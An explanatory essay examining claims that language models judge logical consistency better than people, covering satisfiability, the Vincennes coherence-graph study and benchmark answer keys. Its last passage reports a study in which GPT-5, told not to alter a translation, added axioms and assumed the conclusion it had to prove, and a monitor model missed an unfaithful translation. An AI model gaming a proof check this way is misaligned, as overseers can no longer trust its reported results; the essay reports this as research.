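# Claims that language models judge logical consistency better than people

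## What it means to judge consistency, and to do it better than people

A set of statements is consistent if they can all be true together, and inconsistent if they cannot. A consistency judgement is a decision about which is the case. People make such judgements when they compare two witnesses' accounts or notice that a novelist has contradicted an earlier detail. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make them too when a user asks whether a set of statements can all be true.

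Some researchers have written that models already judge consistency better than people. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, reported "superhuman performance" by ChatGPT 4 at rating pairs of statements about a 1988 naval decision. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) repeated the result and added that some models can rate every pair in a set "with superhuman fidelity" from a single prompt. Whether such claims are right depends on the evidence and on what "consistent" and "superhuman" mean. "Consistent" has an exact meaning that is easy to forget in practice, while "superhuman" has several very different meanings.

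### When statements can all be true

The psychologists Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, call a set of statements consistent if there is at least one possibility in which they are all true. Logicians have a formal version of this, called satisfiability. They mark each basic statement, meaning one that contains no "not", "and", "or" or "if", as true or false. One complete way of marking them is a valuation. *Semantic concepts*, a textbook chapter from the Open Logic Project, defines sentences as jointly satisfiable if some valuation makes them all true.

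The statements "If the valve is open, the pump is running", "The valve is open", and "The pump is not running" are built from two basic statements, so a truth table for them lists all four possible valuations.

| Valve open? | Pump running? | "If the valve is open, the pump is running" | "The valve is open" | "The pump is not running" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | false |
| yes | no | false | true | true |
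| no | yes | true | false | false |
| no | no | true | false | true |

By the textbook convention, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its consequence is false. No row has "true" in all three right-hand columns, so the set is inconsistent. But any two of the statements are both true in at least one row, so a judge who checked the set only pair by pair would miss the inconsistency.

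A set of statements can therefore be inconsistent as a whole even when every pair in it is consistent. Johnson-Laird and colleagues give another example, modelled on Chernobyl, in which engineers went on believing that the reactor was intact after firemen had shown them lumps of graphite from inside it. They also point out that a set of any size can be inconsistent even though dropping any one statement would make it consistent, so checking every group of three, or of ten, doesn't guarantee consistency either. But if any part of a set is inconsistent, the whole set is too. The statements that a zoo has at least four giraffes, that it has at most two Martians, and that every giraffe there is a Martian cannot all be true, and the Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions* points out that adding another sentence cannot make them consistent.

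This matters for the claims about models because much of the work behind them compares statements in pairs. Huntsman and Thomas ask models to build a coherence graph, a network that links statements positively where two fit together and negatively where they conflict. A graph of the valve statements based on logic alone would have no negative links. Huntsman and Thomas recognize this gap and sketch a way to rate triples and larger groups, but they leave extending their method of generating test items to such groups for future work.

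Deduction can also be described in terms of consistency. Premises entail a conclusion when no possibility makes the premises true and the conclusion false. *Validity*, a page from a University of Oxford logic tutorial, calls the premises plus the negation of the conclusion the "counterexample set". The argument is valid exactly when that set is inconsistent. The three valve statements are the counterexample set of a simple argument: if the valve is open, the pump is running; the valve is open; so the pump is running. Anyone who sees that the conclusion follows has in effect seen that the three statements are inconsistent. Conversely, one can test a set for consistency by picking a statement and trying to prove its negation from the others. Joining the statements of an inconsistent set with "and" produces a contradiction in the textbook sense, a single sentence that is false on every valuation.

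A test of valid inference is therefore partly a test of consistency, so the large literature on deductive reasoning has some bearing on the question here. But turning an inference problem into a consistency problem requires negating the conclusion, which is easy to get wrong in English. "Someone is not here" looks like the negation of "Someone is here", though both can be true at once. Inconsistent premises also cause difficulty because, by the definition of validity, they entail everything. This makes "2+2=5, so it is raining" a valid argument, and a person who marks it as a bad one loses a point on a validity test despite understanding what is wrong with the premise.

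### What checking costs

A truth table for *n* basic statements has 2^*n* rows, which means four rows for the valve and the pump and a little over a million for twenty statements. Johnson-Laird and colleagues calculate that a machine checking a million rows per second would need more than 40 quadrillion years for a hundred statements.

Truth tables are a crude method, and modern solvers (programs that decide satisfiability) usually skip most of the rows. Still, nobody has found a method that is fast on every set, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* observes that checking a finite set of sentences for consistency is the satisfiability problem, SAT, and SAT is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that if someone supplies a valuation that makes every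 statement true, confirming it is quick, and that a fast method for finding such valuations would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to confirm. Whether any such method exists is the P versus NP question. Most specialists expect that none does, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved at the end of November.

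A verdict of "consistent" is easier to back up than a verdict of "inconsistent". One valuation that makes every statement in a set true proves that the set is consistent, but a proof of inconsistency has to rule out every valuation, and even the shortest one may be enormous. Its length depends on the method of proof. Suppose eleven pigeons each have a hole, there are only ten holes, and no two pigeons share. People see at once that this is impossible. But the encyclopedia cites a 1985 result by Haken that proofs of this principle by resolution, the method inside many automated theorem provers, grow at least exponentially with the number of holes. A problem that is hard for one kind of judge can therefore be trivial for another, and this could also be true of a person and a neural network.

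Consistency is harder to judge when statements use "every" and "some" to talk about objects and the relations between them, as in first-order logic. The problem is then undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer for every set of statements in finite time. A systematic search for a contradiction will eventually find one if the set is inconsistent, but it may run forever if the set is consistent.

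People can still spot the contradiction in the valve example. The results concern worst cases and sets that grow without limit, while the sets people meet in daily life are mostly small. Many also consist of plain facts and rules of the type "if this and this, then that", which logicians call Horn clauses and which can be checked quickly. In the valve set, applying the rule to the open valve shows that the pump is running, which contradicts "The pump is not running". Beliefs also fall into separate groups. As Johnson-Laird and colleagues put it, what someone believes about Walt Whitman has nothing to do with what they believe about golf. A hundred basic statements that fall into twenty unrelated groups of five need 20 × 32 = 640 rows in all, instead of 2^100. But checking each group separately can miss a conflict between groups. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak based an account of rationality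 on limits like these, in which a rational agent need only draw some of the inferences that follow from its beliefs.

The mathematics of hard cases therefore doesn't rule out high scores on ordinary items, for people or for models. But it does make a score close to meaningless without a description of the sets that were judged. According to *LogiConBench*, a benchmark that generates logical problems of controllable depth, leading models already exceed 95% accuracy on earlier tests of logical consistency. On the harder of its own two tasks, the best of fourteen models got 34% exactly right.

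### Two things that are easily mistaken for it

Statements are logically consistent if they can all be true together, which is a very weak requirement. "The pump is new" and "The pump has failed" are consistent, even though a new pump is less likely to fail. How strongly one statement supports another, or how plausible the two are together, is a question about evidence, and people who study coherence are often interested in that question. Huntsman and Thomas explicitly use "coherence" to cover explanatory, analogical and several other relations besides deduction. This is reasonable to study, but matching good coherence ratings does not show that a model is skilled at logic.

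A study's response scale can show confusion about what is being judged. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* describes an experiment in which two versions of ChatGPT rated the "logical consistency" of pairs of statements from 0 to 10. Two statements either can both be true or cannot, so it is unclear what a 6 would mean. It might express plausibility or the model's doubt about the right verdict, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

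Whether statements are consistent can depend on word meanings and background facts as well as logical form. "Jane's only brother is shorter than her" and "Jane's only brother is taller than her" contradict each other because of what "shorter" and "taller" mean, but a truth table that treats them as two unrelated basic statements shows them as jointly satisfiable. Robinson Crusoe strips off his clothes, swims out to the wreck and fills his pockets with biscuit, which is inconsistent only if the reader assumes that he can't have pockets without clothes. Whoever writes a test has to decide which background facts count and tell the judges.

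A model's own consistency is whether its separate answers fit together, which is different from its skill at judging statements that someone else supplies. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. The forecaster must then give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because winning requires surviving. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, which anyone can see without knowing the true probabilities. In the paper's checks of this kind, GPT-4 was a very inconsistent forecaster. A model could well spot the conflict if it saw both forecasts together, and still produce them in two separate conversations.

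### What "superhuman" may mean

In its weakest sense, "superhuman" means that a model scores above the average untrained participant, perhaps a student or an online worker who has never studied logic. That is a real finding if it holds, but a modest one, because in most experiments about half the human participants also beat the average. A stronger sense requires the model to outscore people trained in logic or in the subject of the statements. An even stronger sense requires it to outscore the best individual anyone can find, which is roughly what "superhuman" means in chess, where engines outplay every grandmaster.

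In the strongest sense, the model would have to beat a group of experts who have plenty of time and a solver. On short sets of propositional statements, even a flawless model may be unable to do this. The solver makes no mistakes, so the experts can go wrong only in translating English into logic, and if they translate correctly, the model can at best tie. A model could beat them where the translation is the hard part, or where there is too much text for any group to get through. Evidence of superhuman judgement in this sense would therefore have to come from long or messy material, not from tidy puzzles.

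All four senses compare overall scores, and a judge with a better overall score can still give some very poor individual verdicts. A model could get 95 of 100 sets right while people average 85, yet make all five of its errors on sets that every person finds obvious. Human errors are also uneven, since people do very badly on certain forms of statement and hardly ever fail on others.

This problem occurs in practice in chess. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level, on 200,000 random positions without pawns. Rotating or mirroring such a board doesn't change who should win. Yet in 0.09% of the positions, about 180 of them, some rotation or reflection moved the engine's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that cut its own estimate of Black's winning chances from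 68% to zero. A novice can recognise such blunders. More computation helped, but slowly. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Someone who wants to hand over a task therefore can't rely on a better average score to show that the system will never do worse than a person.

Suppose a team reports that a model gave the right verdict on 184 of 200 sets of statements, while people averaged 160. Five conditions must hold before this result supports a claim of superhuman judgement.

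1. The answer key, meaning the verdicts that count as correct. If ten of its 200 verdicts are wrong, a perfect judge scores 190, and some of the model's apparent successes may consist in sharing the key's mistakes.
2. The human baseline, the measured performance of a described group of people on the same items. An average of 160 from hurried volunteers and an average of 160 from logic lecturers support quite different claims.
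3. Matched conditions. The gap of 24 might shrink or vanish if the model received a definition of "consistent" and some worked examples while the people received only the bare question.
4. The scoring. If 150 of the sets happen to be consistent, a judge who answers "consistent" every time scores 150 without reading a word. A sound method separates sensitivity, the ability to tell inconsistent sets from consistent ones, from response bias, a leaning toward one answer whatever the item.
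5. The scope. Two hundred short sets about valves and pumps are evidence about short sets of that kind. To say that the model would also beat a lawyer at finding the conflict between clause 4 and clause 212 of a contract, one needs some reason to think that the skill carries over.

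## The claim that GPT-4 outdid an expert on the USS Vincennes propositions

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had followed the aircraft on radar as track 4131 after it left Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The captain had to decide whether it was an airliner or an F-14 fighter coming to attack his ship, and he wrongly concluded that it was an F-14.

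The philosopher Paul Thagard later built a model of that decision in *Adversarial Problem Solving* (1992). In the summer of 2024, Huntsman and Thomas compared GPT-4's judgements with those in his model and called the result superhuman. They knew of no earlier study that compared language models with people on this task.

### A graph for reaching a decision

Thagard's model is a coherence graph. Some of its statements are evidence, which he copied almost word for word from the official investigation report. Others are hypotheses, which belong to one of two stories: either track 4131 was attacking or it was a commercial flight. The main part of the graph has 21 statements, and Thagard linked 36 of the 210 possible pairs. He chose the links and their signs by hand.

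A program can then use the graph to split the statements into an accepted group and a rejected group, cutting negative links and keeping positive ones intact where possible. Each split is scored by adding the weights on the links it cuts and reversing the sign, and the program chooses the split with the highest score. Suppose "it was an F-14" and "it intended to attack" share a link of +1, and each has a link of −1 to "it was an airliner". Separating the airliner statement from the other two cuts both negative links and scores −(−1 − 1) = 2. Separating the attack statement instead cuts one positive link and one negative link and scores 0, so the program chooses the first split. It still has to choose which side to accept, and modellers usually settle that by giving direct observations priority over guesses.

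A negative link makes the program less likely to accept both statements. Two statements can get a negative link because they contradict each other or, under Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, because they are competing hypotheses. In that theory, a hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains, and two hypotheses compete if they separately explain the same evidence, unless one helps explain the other or both are parts of a single explanation.

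Rain and a sprinkler compete in this sense to explain a wet lawn, though both may have wetted it. If each had an independent 30% chance of happening last night, and nothing else could have wetted the grass, finding it wet raises the chance that the sprinkler ran to about 59%. Learning that it also rained brings the chance back down to 30%. Someone modelling how people settle on explanations therefore has a good reason to put a negative link between "it rained" and "the sprinkler ran", even though the two statements are logically consistent.

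### How GPT-4 rated the pairs

Huntsman and Thomas kept Thagard's 36 links and asked GPT-4 how consistent the two statements in each linked pair were. The model rated every pair ten times, with background from the investigation report's executive summary in its prompt. Huntsman and Thomas took the median of the ten ratings, rescaled it to match Thagard's plus and minus signs, and looked at the four pairs where GPT-4 and Thagard differed most.

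The prompt in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* was a variant of one from *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024), which first reported the 0-to-10 ratings that the later paper describes. In the earlier study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to explain how two claims were logically related before rating them, and each model did this a hundred times per pair. The researchers judged the ratings reasonable themselves and had no human ratings to compare them with.

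Some of the answers show how easily a consistency rating can be based on something other than consistency. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave a 0 to the pair of claims that the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated and that the earth is flat. Its explanation was that the two contradict each other because science supports the first and rejects the second, but a false claim can be consistent with a true one.

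Huntsman and colleagues saw no such errors from GPT-4. But one answer they present as reasonable is wrong by the definition of consistency. "Flat planets have red skies" and "The earth is flat" can both be true. Together they imply that the earth has a red sky, so adding "The earth has a blue sky" makes the set inconsistent. GPT-4 identified the implication and gave the pair a 5, on the grounds that the claims were neither completely consistent nor completely inconsistent. The pair should have scored 10, because there is no conflict until the third statement is added.

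In the same paper, from January 2024, neither version of ChatGPT recognised a known paradox about what Alice believes Bob assumes about her own beliefs. A footnote on that failure calls it "unreasonable to expect an LLM to compete with a professional logician" in evaluating consistency, though it adds that future systems might. The Vincennes comparison came a few months later and again used GPT-4, so "superhuman" there can hardly have meant better than a logician.

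### The four disagreements

Huntsman and Thomas preferred GPT-4's rating in all four cases. The table lists the pairs. The two positive signs are inferences from Thagard's theory, which positively links evidence to a hypothesis that explains it.

| Hypothesis | Other statement | Thagard's link | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 4131 was an F-14 | It was taking off | negative | yes |
| It intended to attack | It was taking off | negative | yes |
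| It intended to attack | It was not responding to warnings on the air distress frequencies | positive (inferred) | yes |
| It was a commercial airliner | Nobody had reported electronic emissions from it, though F-14s can fly without emitting | positive (inferred) | yes |

GPT-4 was right about the two pairs that involve taking off. F-14s take off like any other aircraft, and a pilot at an airfield who means to attack a ship has to take off first. If a negative link meant "these cannot both be true", Thagard's negative links for both pairs would be mistakes.

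But according to *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Thagard recognised that both pairs were consistent and treated them as inconsistent "for technical reasons". The paper doesn't state those reasons, but the likely one is competition between hypotheses. "It was taking off" is labelled as part of the commercial story, while the F-14 and the intention to attack belong to the other story. If hypotheses from both stories explained the same radar evidence, they would compete under the theory, like the rain and the sprinkler. The two pairs also share a statement, so both may well reflect a single modelling choice.

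GPT-4's ratings of the other two pairs are harder to defend. An intention to attack would explain why an aircraft ignored radio warnings, and being an airliner would explain why nobody picked up a fighter's radar. Thagard's theory calls for positive links in both cases, so GPT-4 must have rated these pairs as less consistent than he did. The reasons Huntsman and Thomas found in its outputs fit that reading. GPT-4 mentioned technical failures and misunderstandings as possible causes of the radio silence, and pointed out that airliners give off navigation and communication signals.

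These are sensible remarks about evidence. If a broken radio could also explain the silence, the silence is only weak evidence of hostility. If airliners normally emit signals, an airliner with no reported emissions is a little surprising. But neither remark shows that the statements conflict. An attacking pilot can ignore the radio even if innocent pilots sometimes miss calls.

Track 4131 in the airliner pair was in fact a commercial airliner. If the investigation report was also right that nobody had reported emissions from it, both statements were true at the same time, so they cannot be inconsistent. A low rating for that pair would be a logical error, even if it accurately reflected what an expert would expect to see.

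So if GPT-4's ratings of these two pairs fell on the inconsistent side of the scale, GPT-4 was right in two of the four disagreements and Thagard in the other two. If the pairs were judged by plausibility instead, GPT-4 might do better than Thagard on all four. But that would compare their judgments about aircraft and radio procedure, and nobody has established the right answers to those questions.

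### Why four pairs cannot carry the claim

Even if GPT-4 had been right all four times, we would know little about its accuracy, because Huntsman and Thomas gave no verdicts on the other 32 pairs. On some of those, GPT-4 and Thagard could have agreed on a wrong answer, or differed by a smaller amount with Thagard right. Four wins out of four is also not very surprising. If a coin flip decided each disagreement, one side or the other would win all four one time in eight. If the two pairs about taking off count as a single case, one side or the other would win all three cases one time in four.

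Ranking pairs by the size of the gap between Thagard's and GPT-4's judgments also picks out cautious ratings as well as wrong ones. Thagard's links in this graph were either plus or minus, so he could not mark mild support, while GPT-4 could give any rating from 0 to 10. If the ratings are rescaled linearly so that 0 becomes −1 and 10 becomes +1, a median rating of 6 becomes +0.2. That is 0.8 away from a plus, even though both indicate support.

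Huntsman and Thomas decided each case themselves, knowing which rating was the model's, and appealed to "a bit of introspection and common sense". For the radio and emissions pairs, they also read GPT-4's explanations and relied on them in its favour. They did not weigh Thagard's reasons in the same way, and the fact that he had regarded two of the pairs as consistent all along appeared only in the later paper. Blind judging would have removed part of this problem, but the judges would also have needed to see the reasons on both sides or on neither.

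GPT-4 and Thagard were doing different tasks. GPT-4 had instructions to rate consistency, a background text and ten attempts at each pair. Thagard was preparing the input for a model of a decision, and nobody had asked him to rate anything for consistency. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included accounts of the disaster, so its ratings may have drawn on information about which aircraft track 4131 was. Thagard knew which aircraft it was, but he was modelling a captain who did not. That matters because an earlier model used in this method had treated a claim's falsity as inconsistency.

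Thagard is also only one person, whom Huntsman and Thomas call "a skilled human" and *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* calls "an expert human". He was an expert on explanatory coherence, which is why his signs follow that theory. But the later paper treats the result as grounds for confidence that models "can outperform humans" at such ratings. One modeller's signs cannot establish how people in general, or logicians, perform. That would require a proper sample of the group in question.

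The comparison still has value because its statements came from a real inquiry into a decision that led to 290 deaths, whereas most tests of consistency use invented puzzles. GPT-4 handled the statements well enough to expose two links that a reader could easily mistake for contradictions, which is useful to anyone who builds coherence graphs by hand and wants a second opinion. Huntsman also put the data and scripts online, so a panel of independent judges could still review all 36 pairs.

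### Whole graphs from a single prompt

Huntsman and Thomas's *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* also makes a bigger claim, that some models rate whole sets of statements "with superhuman fidelity". That claim rests on the other half of the paper, a benchmark unrelated to the Vincennes.

The benchmark does have an exact answer key, which the Vincennes comparison lacked. Huntsman and Thomas start with a graph whose positive and negative links they already know, and generate statements to fit it. They divide the links among groups in which every statement is linked to every other, and give each group its own subject, such as a room in a house. When two statements have a negative link, one gives their shared subject a property and the other denies it. Statements with a positive link say compatible things about their shared subject, and statements with no link have no subject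 in common.

One of their examples has five statements:

- a: the living room is hot
- b: the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold
- c: the kitchen is bright
- d: the kitchen is hot and the bedroom is hot
- e: the living room is bright and the bedroom is cold

Here *a* and *b* conflict over the living room, *b* and *d* over the kitchen, and *d* and *e* over the bedroom. There is a positive link between *a* and *e*, since a living room can be hot and bright. There is no link between *a* and *c*, which concern different rooms.

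The test used more stripped-down wording, such as "q_1 is P AND q_2 is P", with an exclamation mark for "not". The model had to list all the links in response to a single prompt, and the prompt's instructions were to leave out any pair without a shared subject. The score therefore partly measures how well the model identifies shared subjects, as well as how well it judges consistency. For example, "The living room is hot" is consistent with both "The kitchen is bright" and "The living room is bright", but in the answer key it is linked only to the second, because both are about the living room.

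Huntsman and Thomas generated 76 graphs with 5 to 23 statements each. Half were sparse, typically with links between about a fifth of the pairs of statements, and half were dense, with links between nearly three quarters. They scored nine models by micro F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. The "micro" version pools all the individual decisions before calculating the score, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

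OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 0.90 on sparse graphs and 0.69 on dense ones. QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese developer Qwen, averaged 0.92 and 0.62, while the small model phi-4 scored around 0.4 on both. The researchers also tried using a number to express uncertainty about each property, for example by replacing "P" with "0.619 * P". This hardly changed the scores, but the prompt told the models to count anything from 0.5 upward as P, so they only had to compare each number with a threshold.

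The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks. Huntsman and Thomas describe three possible labels for a pair: consistent, inconsistent and unrelated. If all three count in the score, micro F1 is the share of pairs labelled correctly. A model that labelled every pair unrelated would then score about 0.80 on a typical sparse graph, where about four fifths of pairs are unrelated, and about 0.27 on a typical dense graph. o1-mini's 0.69 on dense graphs would then be a greater improvement over that baseline than the 0.90.

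Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference*, an August 2025 revision of the same paper, reported that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini rebuilt sparse graphs without error half of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would very probably do better.

Graphs built from ordinary prose have no answer key to check them against. In his slides for *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman shows five runs of o3-mini on statements from a televised White House meeting about the war in Ukraine. The model rated one pair of statements about diplomacy 3, 0, 0, 0 and 5, and it linked another pair in only three of the five runs. To handle this variation, Huntsman combines many runs, which makes the graph more stable but can't show that it is right.

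The prompt for those runs also instructs the model to ignore whether the statements are true, but then says that a pair with one true statement and one false one should get a 0. "Track 4131 was an airliner" is true and "The captain recognised it as an airliner" is false, yet the two are consistent. A model that followed the second instruction literally would repeat GPT-3.5's mistake about evolution and the flat earth.

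Huntsman and Thomas did not give people the generated-graph test, so the claim of "superhuman fidelity" is not based on a human score. No later study seems to have tested people on these graphs either. In a later talk, *Motivating coherence-driven inference via sheaves*, Huntsman calls it plausible that models and people both construct graphs that are good approximations, but presents this as a conjecture.

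The largest graphs have 23 statements and so 253 pairs. People working through them unaided would probably get bored and make mistakes, and a good model might well beat a group of such volunteers. A patient person with pencil and paper should do much better, since they only need to check whether the two statements in each pair share a subject and whether one asserts a property that the other denies. A programmer could write a short script to do this and get every pair right, and a model could at best match that result.

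## How the right answers are established

The generated graphs in Huntsman and Thomas's benchmark came with a known answer for every pair of statements, while the Vincennes pairs had no known answers. Researchers can establish the right answers by computing them from logical formulas, planting contradictions in real text, or asking experts. All three methods produce some wrong answers. Claims of superhuman judgement are unusually sensitive to these errors, because a judge who is more accurate than the answer key loses points when it correctly disagrees with the key.

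### Computing the verdicts

*LogiConBench*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a program to compute its answer key. The program builds a graph of formulas, starting with a basic statement, *p*, and linking it to related formulas such as "not p", "p and q" and "p or q", where *q* is another basic statement picked at random. It then expands each new formula in the same way, so the graph can grow to any size. Each link shows a logical relation. An arrow means that one formula implies another, as "p and q" implies "p", and a cross means that exactly one of the two is true, as with "p" and "not p".

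To make a test item, the program picks two to five formulas that are near each other in the graph and finds the shortest route of links that joins them. It then tries out truth values along the route. An arrow from "p and q" to "p" means that if "p and q" is true, "p" must be true, but if "p and q" is false, "p" can be either. The program lists every combination of values that satisfies all the links on the route as consistent. Five formulas have 32 possible combinations, and those not on the list count as inconsistent.

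The program also rewrites formulas in equivalent forms, for instance "if p then q" as "not p or q", and turns them into English with templates. It fills the templates with random nouns, verbs and adjectives from the lexical database WordNet, and "p and q" becomes "First, A. Second, B." The resulting English is unnatural, but the items are easy to produce, and the released collection has 280,000 of them.

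In one task, the model receives the statements, each marked true or false, and has to decide whether the combination is contradictory. In a harder task, it has to list every consistent combination. For "The valve is open" and "The valve is open and the pump is running", three of the four combinations are consistent. The fourth is contradictory because it makes the longer statement true and the shorter one false.

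In *LogiConBench*'s tests, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models of 2025, mostly got 85 to 95% of the single verdicts right. GPT-5 had the best score on the listing task, the 34% mentioned earlier, which was its average over sets of two to five statements with three worked examples in its prompt. Most of the other models scored close to zero on that task.

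Much of the gap between 90% and 34% comes from the scoring, since one wrong combination makes the whole list count as wrong. With the same prompt, GPT-5 got 92% of single verdicts right on sets of three statements, which have eight combinations. If it judged each combination separately with that accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right about 53% of the time. It scored 51%. For sets of four, the same calculation gives 31%, and GPT-5 scored 30%.

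For sets of two, the calculation predicts 75%, but GPT-5 got only 41%. The calculation is rough, because the single-verdict task used equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent combinations and the lists do not. Still, I would expect a pure reasoning problem to get easier as the sets shrink, so it is strange that GPT-5 can list all the consistent combinations for half of the three-statement sets but does worse when there are only four combinations.

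 The key or the wording of the items may be part of the explanation.

Nobody seems to have published LogiConBench scores for the models of late 2026. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems whose answers come from running code, covers newer systems. The seven models tested scored between 44.6% and 77.6% on the harder part, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were the most accurate. These are general logic problems, so the scores can't be used to update the 34% figure. A current model with access to a programming tool could also write a short script to list the combinations, and would then be able to go wrong only in interpreting the English.

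### Checking a computed key

A program that passes truth values along a route of links can miss a contradiction, because it does not check whether the statements can all be true together. Suppose the question is whether "The valve is open and the pump is running" can be true while "The valve is closed or the pump is running" is false. If the program follows a route through the valve, the first statement makes "The valve is closed" false. An "or" statement with one false half can still be false, so the program finds no contradiction. But the first statement also implies that the pump is running, which makes the second statement true. The program finds this contradiction only if it follows a route through the pump.

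In that example, the route through the pump is also the shorter one, so a program looking for the shortest route would find it if the graph had the right links. But for some sets, no route is good enough. Take these three:

- The valve is open.
- The pump is running.
- The valve is open and the pump is running.

The first two statements cannot both be true while the third is false. But the third can be false while the valve is open, if the pump is off, or while the pump is running, if the valve is closed. The valve can also be open while the pump is running. Rules that compare two formulas at a time therefore miss this inconsistency, however many other formulas the route visits. Coherence graphs built from pairs have the same gap, but here it would put errors into the answer key.

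Every link that *LogiConBench* describes joins two formulas. If the released labels came only from those links and were not corrected later, sets like this one would have wrong labels. The code and data are public, so anyone can check the labels with truth tables. Each item uses at most nine basic statements, so its table has at most 512 rows, and an ordinary computer could check the whole collection quickly.

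A worked example in the version of the paper submitted for review contains errors that are easy to miss without a truth table. Its formulas are "p or not u", "p", and "s and not p". The example lists the combination in which only "p" is true as consistent, but this is impossible because "p or not u" is true whenever "p" is. It lists the combination in which only "p or not u" is true as inconsistent, but this happens when *p*, *u* and *s* are all false. These errors are not evidence that the published data contain the same mistakes.

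Small errors in the answer key greatly lower scores when a model has to get every label in a set right. Each five-statement set has 32 labels, so if 2% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would match the key on only about 52% of these sets.

Other benchmarks use a solver. *SATBench* (2025) turns formulas of the kind used in the satisfiability problem into 2,100 story puzzles, which solvers, language models and people all helped check. The puzzles directly test joint consistency. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, got 65% right on the hard unsatisfiable puzzles, where guessing would get 50%. *LogicSkills*, a benchmark listed among the 2026 publications of the Munich research centre MCML, uses the solver Z3 to check every item. *LogicGraph* (2026), which tests whether models can find several proofs of the same conclusion, builds each problem backwards from the conclusion so that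 the record of valid derivations is complete. The paper's stated reason is that people would make too many mistakes labelling all the derivations by hand.

### Which logic to use

A solver checks consistency relative to a logic, which somebody has to choose. Consider "All unicorns are hairy" and "No unicorns are hairy". Most readers would probably call these contradictory. In modern logic they are consistent, because "All unicorns are hairy" means only that there are no hairless unicorns. If there are no unicorns at all, both statements are true. In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "All unicorns are hairy" implies that some unicorns exist, so the two statements can't both be true. Philosophers call this implication existential import.

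*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of logic can matter. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion about how categories overlap, such as "All hairy animals are mammals; all unicorns are hairy animals; so some unicorns are mammals". Traditional logic recognises 24 valid forms. Modern logic accepts only 15, because the conclusions of the other nine require something to exist that the premises don't guarantee exists. The team wrote 9,600 syllogisms in these 24 forms, in Chinese and English, half with a subject that exists and half with one that doesn't.

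GPT-5 always accepted the 15 forms that are valid in modern logic and rejected the other nine, so it scored 100% by the modern key and 62.5% (15 out of 24) by the traditional key. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny open model, accepted almost everything when it answered without a reasoning phase, so it scored about 62.5% by the modern key and 100% by the traditional key. Every item in the test is valid in traditional logic, so a program that answered "valid" to all 9,600 items would also have scored 100% by the traditional key.

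Both models are the same in those two sets of scores. A study that used the traditional key could report that GPT-5 was far worse than a model small enough to run on a phone. According to Zang and colleagues, existing syllogism datasets are typically based on traditional logic, though this is often left unstated.

The result also applies to consistency. If we combine the premises of each form with the negation of its conclusion, all 24 sets are inconsistent in traditional logic, but nine of them are consistent in modern logic. A test writer also cannot assume that a model always uses the same reading. Gemini 3 Pro Preview agreed with the modern key on 99% of the English items in one half of the test and 64% in the other, where the halves differed in whether the subject of the syllogism exists.

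The word "if" causes similar trouble. "If the valve is open, the pump is running" and "If the valve is open, the pump is not running" are consistent by the textbook convention, because both are true when the valve is closed. Someone who has never studied logic may reasonably feel that the two statements conflict. If a model has learned the textbook convention from its training data and the human volunteers have not, the model can outscore them on such items just by applying that definition. A test can follow either convention as long as its instructions explain which one applies. It can also leave out the items on which the conventions differ, which is probably safer when comparing models with untrained people.

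### Errors in translation

The solver works on formulas but the judges read English, so the answer key can differ from a reader's judgment even when the solver makes no mistakes. *LogiConBench* translates a formula that is true when at least one of its parts is true as "Either (i) A, or (ii) B, or (iii) C". Many people take "either … or" to mean that only one of the options holds, which is arguably a legitimate reading. If A and B are both true, these readers will see a contradiction, but the key lists the combination as consistent.

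Translating English into logical formulas is harder than the reverse. Before a solver can check a contract or a witness statement, someone has to turn it into formulas, and the solver's result applies only to those formulas. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested how GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 handle this step, using 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion. The models had to translate the premises into axioms for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and then prove or refute the conclusion. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but it cannot check whether the axioms match the English.

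One problem asked about "a design by Max", meaning a design that Max made. DeepSeek-R1 translated it as a design that Max adores, and its reasoning mentioned the reinterpretation. It then gave a wrong answer based on a proof that Lean accepted. The researchers had used another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to look for unfaithful translations, but it missed this one.

When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no evidence that they systematically distorted the translation to make a proof succeed. They usually reported failure instead. But when the researchers split the work into two stages and told the models not to change the translation in the second, GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases the team analysed, GPT-5 assumed the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the two stages reveals this kind of error immediately.

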